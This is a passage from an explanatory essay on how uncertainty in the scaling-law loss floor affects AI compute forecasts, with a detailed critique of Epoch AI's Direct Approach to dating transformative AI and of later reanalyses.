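A natural choice for δ is 0.03 nats per token, the standard error of the constant in Epoch AI's refit. If the true floor is higher than assumed by this amount, a target 0.10 above the assumed floor is 0.07 above the true one, and the compute needed rises by a factor of (0.10/0.07)^5.6, or about 7. For a target 0.05 above the assumed floor, the factor is (0.05/0.02)^5.6, or about 170.

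The table converts these factors into years at two growth rates from Epoch AI, which finds that training compute grows by a factor of 5 a year and the total computing power of newly sold AI chips by a factor of 2.5. Growth in training compute might slow to about the second rate if developers can no longer keep lengthening training runs or devoting a larger share of their chips to a single run.

| Target's distance above the assumed floor (nats) | Extra compute if the floor is 0.03 higher | Delay at 5× a year | Delay at 2.5× a year |
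|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.8 times | 0.4 years | 0.6 years |
| 0.20 | 2.5 times | 0.6 years | 1.0 years |
| 0.10 | 7 times | 1.2 years | 2.2 years |
| 0.05 | 170 times | 3.2 years | 5.6 years |
| 0.04 | 2,400 times | 4.8 years | 8.5 years |
| 0.03 or less | Unreachable | – | – |

Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth of training compute is 4 to 6 times a year, so the delay from needing 170 times as much compute is 2.9 to 3.7 years.

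Better training methods would shorten the delays. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. Combined with the growth in compute itself, this means effective compute grows 30-fold a year, so the delay for a 170-fold increase falls to a year and a half. But that estimate comes from benchmark scores, and the compute needed for a fixed loss may fall at a different rate. Better methods also can't reach a target loss below the entropy of the text.

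Underestimating the floor shifts the forecast date more than overestimating it by the same amount. Suppose the target is 0.05 nats above the assumed floor and compute grows fivefold a year. If the true floor is 0.03 nats lower than assumed, reaching the target takes 14 times less compute, and the date moves forward by 1.6 years. If the floor is 0.03 nats higher, the date moves back by 3.2 years. Symmetrical uncertainty about the floor therefore produces a range of dates with a long tail of late dates.

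### A target of 1.85 nats

Researchers have fitted the Chinchilla formula to DeepMind's runs and obtained three estimates of the irreducible loss, 1.69, 1.82 and 1.89 nats per token. A forecast of when models will reach a loss of 1.85 depends heavily on which estimate is used. The target is 0.16 nats above the first and 0.03 above the second. If the third is right, the target is below the irreducible loss and no amount of compute would reach it.

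The table shows the training compute that each version of the formula requires, assuming the best division between model size and data.

| Coefficients | Constant, E | Operations needed to reach 1.85 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's original fit | 1.693 | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Epoch AI's refit | 1.817 | 3.8 × 10²⁷ |
| Original fit with only E changed | 1.817 | 1.4 × 10²⁹ |
| Refit including the five outliers | 1.89 | Unreachable |

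Grok 4's training run used about 80 times as much compute as the target requires under the original fit. Under the refit, the target requires about eight times as much compute as Grok 4 used, or another 1.3 years of growth if training compute increases fivefold a year. Both estimates are for DeepMind's text, tokenizer and training methods, so they don't show whether Grok 4 has reached the equivalent loss.

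Even with the refit, it is uncertain whether the target can be reached. If the refit's constant were one standard error higher, at 1.847, the target would be only 0.003 nats above it. Reaching the target would then take about a million times as much compute, with the other coefficients unchanged.

Changing only the floor is a simplification, as the third row of the table shows. Doing so multiplies the compute required by the original fit by about 24,000, whereas using the refitted values for all the coefficients multiplies it by about 630. The refit has a higher floor, but its data exponent is also larger, so the reducible loss shrinks faster, which partly offsets the higher floor. If compute grows fivefold each year, the two factors mean delays of about six and four years.

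### When the other coefficients change too

A new estimate of the floor usually comes with new values for the other coefficients, as it did in the Chinchilla refit. *Skaling* (2026) leaves the floor out of the main fit so that errors in it don't distort those coefficients. The losses of any two runs, L₁ and L₂, include the same floor, E, so it cancels in L₁ − L₂. The researchers fit the other coefficients to such differences, subtract the predicted reducible loss from each run's actual loss, and take the median of the remainders as E. On two datasets, this reduced most of the Chinchilla formula's extrapolation errors. The floor is still an extrapolation because it depends on the fitted curve's prediction of how much of each loss is reducible.

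Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how far forecasts can differ when all the coefficients are free to change. They took four published sets of training runs, including the recovered Chinchilla runs, and fitted the Chinchilla formula to each by the standard method. They then searched for other coefficients that matched the runs at least as well, and compared the predictions for up to 300 times the largest training compute in the set. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the most optimistic and most pessimistic of these fits by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. If compute grows fivefold a year, that is a difference of 1.6 to 3.1 years.

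Part of this spread arises because the standard method doesn't find the best fit. Its final error was between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible. A better search would narrow the spread but might not eliminate it. In a simulated example, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits with errors within 1% of the minimum that differed 75-fold in the compute they required.

The true ranges for the four sets are at least as wide as the published ones, and may be wider, because the search may have missed more extreme fits. The analysis also treats each measured loss as exact, but repeating the runs with new random seeds would slightly change the losses and therefore which curves fit.

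## Forecasts that wait for the gap above the floor to close

Barnett's 2021 forecast used the entropy of English as the human level. Under the Chinchilla formula, a model needs infinite compute to get its loss down to the entropy, so a forecaster who took that target literally would predict that AI never reaches it. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) instead treats the gap between the model's loss and the entropy as small enough when a trained judge can't tell the model's writing from a person's over the length of text that a task requires.

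The method, called the Direct Approach, turns the gap into a length of text, the length into training compute, and the compute into a date. Its main assumption is that indistinguishability implies competence. If no expert can tell a model's scientific papers from those of scientists, the model must be about as good at science as they are. The reverse doesn't hold, since a program can play superhuman Go and still be easy to recognise. A model might therefore do the work well long before it could pass for a person, so the method gives an upper bound on the compute needed.

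### How much text an ideal judge needs

Suppose a judge reads a text one token at a time to decide whether a person or a model wrote it, and both are equally likely at the start. An ideal judge knows the probability p that a person would write each token and the probability q that the model would, and keeps a running total of ln(p/q). If a person is three times as likely as the model to write the next token, seeing it triples the odds of a human author and adds ln 3, or about 1.10, to the total.

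The judge stops when 90% sure. That corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, or a total of ln 9 = 2.20 in either direction. When a person wrote the text, the judge stops at the right threshold about 90% of the time and at the wrong one about 10% of the time. The average total at the end is

0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = 1.76 nats

On human text, each token adds ln(p/q) on average, which is the KL divergence of the model from the text. If the fitted constant E is the entropy, this equals the reducible loss, L − E. Dividing the total by the amount per token gives

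tokens needed ≈ 1.76 / (L − E)

Halving the gap therefore doubles the amount of text the judge needs. Raising the required confidence from 90% to 99% changes 1.76 to 4.50.

When the model wrote the text, the average involves the divergence in the other direction, Σ q ln(q/p), which the loss doesn't measure. The two divergences are about equal if the model is close enough to human writers. But Cao and colleagues found that base models drift towards higher entropy as they continue their own text, so an ideal judge might recognise a long machine-written text sooner than the formula predicts.

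### Slower human judges

Human judges miss most of the evidence that an ideal judge would use. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a person's running total moves more slowly than the ideal judge's by a constant factor, the slowdown s. A person with a slowdown of 10 needs ten times as much text as the ideal judge. They also consider a judge who notices only a tenth of the evidence but uses it perfectly, which gives the same result on average.

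Nobody had measured the factor, so the researchers polled staff at Epoch AI. The median was about 53, and the middle 70% of the distribution ran from about 10 to 290.

The table applies the formula to a model of Chinchilla's size. The first row uses Bryant and Liu's saturating formula, and the others use the Chinchilla formula. The coefficients for the second and third rows come from *Chinchilla Scaling*.

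| Fit | E (nats per token) | Reducible loss | Ideal judge (tokens) | Human judge, s = 53 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryant and Liu | 1.46 | 0.43 | 4 | 220 |
| DeepMind's original | 1.693 | 0.227 | 7.7 | 410 |
| Epoch AI's refit | 1.817 | 0.157 | 11.2 | 595 |
| Refit including the five outliers | 1.89 | About 0.12 | 15 | 800 |

Under the refit, the judge needs about 1.45 times as much text as under the original fit. With DeepMind's printed, rounded coefficients, the ratio would be 1.57. The model is the same in every row, and it seems harder to recognise in the lower rows only because the fit attributes more of its loss to the text and less to the model's errors.

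The figures for the ideal judge are rough. For text, the derivation relies on a theorem about very long sequences, and one odd word can add more than 1.76 nats at once. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, objects to a related assumption, that the judge's certainty ends up close to the threshold. If a model's output is nearly perfect but occasionally contains an obvious giveaway, like a badly drawn hand in a generated picture, the giveaway would take the judge from doubt to near-certainty in one step.

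### From text length to compute and a date

The next input is the length of text over which the model has to pass as human. Barnett and Besiroglu use chess as an example. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves to recognise that a program is playing, the program is practically indistinguishable from a grandmaster, because most games end sooner.

For AI as a whole, they forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. They chose scientific papers because they thought software was most likely to transform the economy by automating science. Epoch AI puts the average paper at 5,600 tokens. Its poll gave a median of about 21,000 tokens for the required length, with an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000.

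For a required length of k tokens, the gap has to shrink to

L − E = 1.76 × s / k

With s = 53 and k = 21,000, this gap is 0.0044 nats per token, about one-fiftieth of Chinchilla's gap under the original fit. The scaling law then gives the training compute needed to reach it, assuming that compute is split optimally between model size and data.

| Required length (tokens) | Gap needed (nats per token) | Operations, original fit | Operations, refit |
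|---|---|---|---|
| 5,600 | 0.017 | 1 × 10³¹ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| 21,000 | 0.0044 | 6 × 10³⁴ | 3 × 10³² |
| 210,000 | 0.00044 | 2 × 10⁴¹ | 1 × 10³⁸ |

Small changes in the judge or the length greatly change the compute estimate. With the original exponents, the middle 70% of Epoch AI's distributions for s and k together give estimates spanning about 14 orders of magnitude. Barnett and Besiroglu had criticised an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra, which compared AI systems with brains and other biological benchmarks, for spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude. Their stronger argument for the new method is that experiments could reduce the uncertainty in its inputs.

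Epoch AI's interactive model projects three trends: spending on the largest training run, operations per dollar, and the efficiency of algorithms. Growth in spending slows as spending approaches a maximum share of world output, which has an 80% range of 0.01% to 1.5%. The model dates transformative AI to the first year when the available compute, adjusted for better algorithms, exceeds the requirement.

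The model also lowers the probability of requirements near or below 10²⁵ operations, because runs of that size had not produced transformative AI. Because the method gives an upper bound, the model moves every requirement towards 10²⁵. Each requirement keeps five sevenths of its distance from 10²⁵, measured in orders of magnitude, so 10³² operations becomes 10³⁰.

### How the floor enters the forecast

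Subtracting E from L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β leaves A/N^α + B/D^β, so raising E from 1.69 to 1.82 would not change the forecast date if the other coefficients stayed the same. In the earlier example, where the target was fixed at 1.85 nats, the same change multiplied the compute required by about 24,000.

The estimate of E still matters because researchers fit all five coefficients together, and a higher E comes with a smaller reducible loss that shrinks faster as compute grows. For a required length of 21,000 tokens, the refit lowers the estimated compute about 200-fold. About a factor of 10 comes from the smaller reducible loss at Chinchilla's size, and the other factor of 20 comes from the faster shrinkage. Halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times as much compute under the refit, compared with 88 times under the original fit.

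The Chinchilla correction therefore moves the two kinds of forecast in opposite directions. It raises the compute needed to reach a loss of 1.85 about 630-fold but lowers the compute needed to narrow the gap above the floor to 0.0044. Adding the five outliers back makes a loss of 1.85 unreachable but further shrinks the gap at Chinchilla's size.

Part of the effect disappears if the forecaster infers the slowdown from what existing models can do, as Barnett recommends in his post *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*. He says a reader who thinks Chinchilla can stay coherent for the length of a tweet but not for a short blog post should choose a slowdown of at least 10 but less than 50. If the refit gives Chinchilla a smaller gap, the same observation implies a smaller slowdown, and the two changes cancel. Only the effect of the gap's faster shrinkage remains, so the 200-fold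 reduction becomes roughly 30-fold.

A more serious problem is that the method works only if E equals the entropy almost exactly. Suppose transformers level off at E but the true entropy of the text is 0.03 nats lower, because all of them miss some pattern. The KL divergence then never falls below 0.03. However large the model, an ideal judge needs at most about 59 tokens, and a judge with a slowdown of 53 needs about 3,100, which is less than an average paper. The forecast would still give a date, because the formula assumes that the gap closes completely. An error of 0.03 nats is only one standard error of the refitted constant. The dispute between Barnett and his critic over what the constant measures is about this kind of gap.

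Sempere calls E a "dangling parameter", since researchers can apparently estimate it only by estimating the other four. Taking a value from elsewhere doesn't solve the problem. Liu surveyed published estimates in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (2024) and found that most were near 0.8 bits per character. At Liu's average of 4.5 characters per token, that is 2.5 nats per token, which can't be the floor for DeepMind's text because the formula predicts a loss of about 1.9 for Chinchilla.

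### Convergence Analysis's tests

In May 2024, shortly after the refit appeared, the research group Convergence Analysis ran Epoch AI's Python notebook with each set of coefficients to test how much the refit changed the forecast. *Now THIS is forecasting* reports the runs.

| Result from the notebook | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Median date of transformative AI | 2054 | 2044 |
| Probability by 2030 | 10% | 19% |
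| Probability by 2050 | 43% | 62% |
| Probability by 2100 | 83% | 89% |
| Median compute (operations) | 10³⁶ | 10³⁴ |

The hundredfold fall in compute is of the same order as the 200-fold fall in the worked example. All five coefficients changed together, so E alone does not account for the ten years. Including the five outliers brought the dates forward even more, although that fit has the highest floor of the three.

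At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, a hundredfold reduction would move the forecast only about three years earlier. The difference is ten years in the notebook, probably because its projected growth is slower by the 2040s, when spending is closer to its limit.

Convergence Analysis also changed the inputs to the interactive model, which then had a median of 2033. The notebook and the interactive model use different estimates for the judge and the text length, so their dates are not directly comparable. In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar had earlier replaced the growth rates with ones from a 2022 forecasting tournament. The table compares the shifts.

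| Change | Version | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refitted scaling law | Notebook | 2054 | 2044 |
| Slowdown of 5–100 instead of 6.6–433 | Interactive | 2033 | 2039 |
| Slowdown of 2–5 | Interactive | 2033 | 2076 |
| Text ten times longer | Interactive | 2033 | 2057 |
| Tournament experts' growth rates | Earlier interactive | 2036 | 2052 |
| Superforecasters' growth rates | Earlier interactive | 2036 | 2065 |

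A judge with a slowdown of 2 to 5 is nearly ideal. With such a judge, the model's gap above the floor has to be about 17 times smaller than with Epoch AI's median judge, which makes the forecast date 43 years later. Requiring a model to pass for ten papers instead of one delays the date by 24 years. With DeepMind's exponents, a tenfold smaller gap takes about 3 million times as much compute, or about 45,000 times after the interactive model's upper-bound adjustment. Assumptions about the judge and the length can matter more than the choice between the two fits.

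Changes in the other direction had little effect. The earliest median Convergence Analysis could produce was 2025, because the model assumes that transformative AI has not yet arrived.

The date also depends heavily on the growth rates. The superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by 6% to 11% a year, compared with 34% to 91% in Epoch AI's model at the time. They also expected slower progress in algorithms. Hadshar found that the difference in spending growth had the largest effect on the date. Even with the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, while their median answer to a direct question was 3.75%. That question was stricter, asking about world output growing more than 15% in a year, but a gap that large also suggests they would have rejected other parts of the model.

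### Liu's 200 years of world output

Liu concluded by the same reasoning that a scaled-up GPT able to write human-like papers would cost 200 years of world output. Liu assumes a judge with a slowdown of 10 who stops at odds of 10 to 1. By the original Chinchilla fit, GPT-4, trained with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, could pass as human for around 170 tokens, or 150 words. A paper of 4,000 words is 27 times as long, so the gap has to be 27 times smaller, which takes about 2 billion times as much compute. If GPT-4 cost $10 million, the new model would cost $2 × 10¹⁶. If world output grew by 2% a year, spending half of it every year would pay for the model by 2133.

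The compute requirement does not explain this late date. Liu estimates about 4 × 10³⁴ operations, which is close to the 6 × 10³⁴ that Epoch AI's median inputs give under the original fit and within Barnett's central range of 10³⁰ to 10³⁵. Liu assumes a better judge than Epoch AI does, which makes the task harder, and a shorter text, which makes it easier. These differences nearly cancel, so both sets of assumptions require the gap to shrink to between 0.004 and 0.005 nats.

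The starting price of computation doesn't explain the difference either. Epoch AI assumed that a dollar bought 4 × 10¹⁷ operations in 2023. At that price, Liu's model would cost five times more than Liu calculated.

The two results differ because Liu keeps prices and algorithms at 2023 levels for more than a century. Epoch AI's model first applies the upper-bound adjustment, which reduces 4 × 10³⁴ operations to about 7 × 10³¹. In the median case, better algorithms then reduce the requirement by a factor of up to 160,000, leaving about 4.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Those would cost about $1 billion at 2023 prices, and the model also includes a decline in hardware prices.

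Liu concludes that the first artificial general intelligence won't be a scaled-up GPT trained on lightly filtered text, and will need better data, a better architecture or something else. This is compatible with the Direct Approach, which only sets an upper limit on the compute the crudest method would need. The approach is a poor guide to when AI will be able to do science.

Liu also roughly estimated the slowdown factor from *Human or Not?*, an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a bot. They were right 60% to 70% of the time after reading 30 to 50 tokens from their partner, which corresponds to 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. Under the original fit, GPT-4's gap is 0.14 nats, so the slowdown would be between 5 and 14, far below the poll's median of 53. With the refit, the gap is about 0.08 nats, and the slowdown falls to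 between 3 and 8.

This estimate is weak because GPT-4 was only one of several bots in the game. The scaling law also describes a model trained only to predict text, and a chatbot's later training changes its probabilities. Still, the game at least provides a measurement. If its range is right, Epoch AI's model overstates how easily language models can pass for people, and the forecast date should be much later.

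Barnett and Besiroglu proposed a more careful experiment. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure who wrote it, and they would be rewarded for speed and well-calibrated confidence. The researchers would compare the number of words the volunteers needed with the number an ideal judge would need. But Liu points out that nobody can calculate the ideal judge's evidence for a particular human text, because nobody knows the true probabilities of human writing. Liu suggests asking people to tell two language models apart, since both sets of probabilities are then known. That would measure the slowdown without an estimate of the entropy, although people might be better or worse at recognising a human author than at telling two models apart.

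### Whether a law for web text applies to science

DeepMind's models were trained mostly on web pages, books and news, while the forecast is about scientific papers. The critic who disputed the meaning of E also asked, in the comments on the LessWrong copy of Barnett's post *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, why the loss on random internet text should be the same as on papers. According to Convergence Analysis, Epoch AI sees no reason why the relationship wouldn't extend to scientific text. Barnett was more cautious in his reply to the critic, saying that he had used the Chinchilla law because it was the best available, and that he wanted data on models trained on scientific tasks but had none.

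The objection is right about the coefficients. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) argues that clear scaling laws exist only for the loss on a fixed collection of training text, and that people often apply them much more widely. The forecast depends on how quickly the gap above the floor closes. A different floor for papers would not change the forecast in itself, because the floor cancels.

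Brandfonbrener and colleagues found a power law between the reducible losses on two collections, with exponents from 0.88 to 1.13, which gives an idea of the possible error. If the factor of proportionality is 1 and papers need a gap of 0.0044 nats, then under the refitted law an exponent of 0.88 would multiply the required compute by about 60, and an exponent of 1.13 would divide it by about 30. These effects are substantial, but smaller than that of a tenfold change in the required length.

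Other commenters doubted that writing convincing scientific papers is the same as doing science. The critic argued that important papers go beyond everything written before them, so a model could match the existing literature while only repeating known ideas. Barnett answered that he wanted to measure how hard it is to train a model to reason reliably over long texts, and that GPT-3.5 already wrote original poems. Another commenter noted that science requires experiments as well as text. Barnett agreed and said it was questionable to assume that good machine reasoning would soon lead to transformative AI.

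The required length is uncertain for a similar reason. A physical law may fit on one line even though finding it took years of thought, so the length of a finished text may be a poor measure of the reasoning behind it. Barnett and Besiroglu considered the required length an even larger source of uncertainty than the scaling law. They suggested testing the method on tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, where they could compare its predictions with the compute that programs had needed.

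The critic also objected that people predict tokens worse than GPT models do, so a low loss can't indicate human-level ability. That argument applies to the fixed targets of the earlier forecasts. The Direct Approach uses only people's ability to recognise a model's writing, not their skill at prediction.

The first known problem Barnett lists is that it is unclear how much a model's loss reveals about what it can do, and he wrote that forecasters may need benchmark results instead. Later research on benchmarks is divided. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) concludes that the relationship between scale and task performance depends on the context. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that if the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed, a simple power law predicts the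 logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests directly from the training budget. A forecast based on this law needs no estimate of the entropy, but someone still has to decide which score would amount to transformative AI.

### What Epoch AI has said since

Epoch AI presents the method as a framework and warns that the dates it produces do not represent the researchers' overall views. Barnett wrote in his original post that the method would most likely be useless for forecasting transformative AI, though he thought the alternatives were probably worse.

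The organisation revised the interactive model several times in 2023. In July it added the upper-bound adjustment, and in October it raised its estimates of growth in spending and algorithmic efficiency. The page now gives a median of 2029, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2084. Hadshar had reported a median of 2036, and Convergence Analysis had reported 2033.

Convergence Analysis reported in May 2024 that Epoch AI intended to adopt the refitted scaling law. Epoch AI last logged a change to the page in March 2024, before the refit appeared, and that change switched off the interactive controls. The page still uses DeepMind's original exponents, so its median of 2029 doesn't include the correction, which would probably make it earlier.

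Besiroglu's own forecast is much later than the model's. In the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), he and Ege Erdil, another author of the Chinchilla refit, gave timelines of 2045 or later. They discussed how much depends on complementary innovations and the wider economy, which the Direct Approach leaves out.

Epoch AI has also measured human judges, but with images. Its *Our latest work* lists a December 2026 result that US adults recognise images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, compared with 71% for early versions of the image generator Midjourney. The forecast depends on an equivalent measurement for trained experts reading long scientific texts, and accuracy on single images can't be converted into a slowdown factor for those readers.
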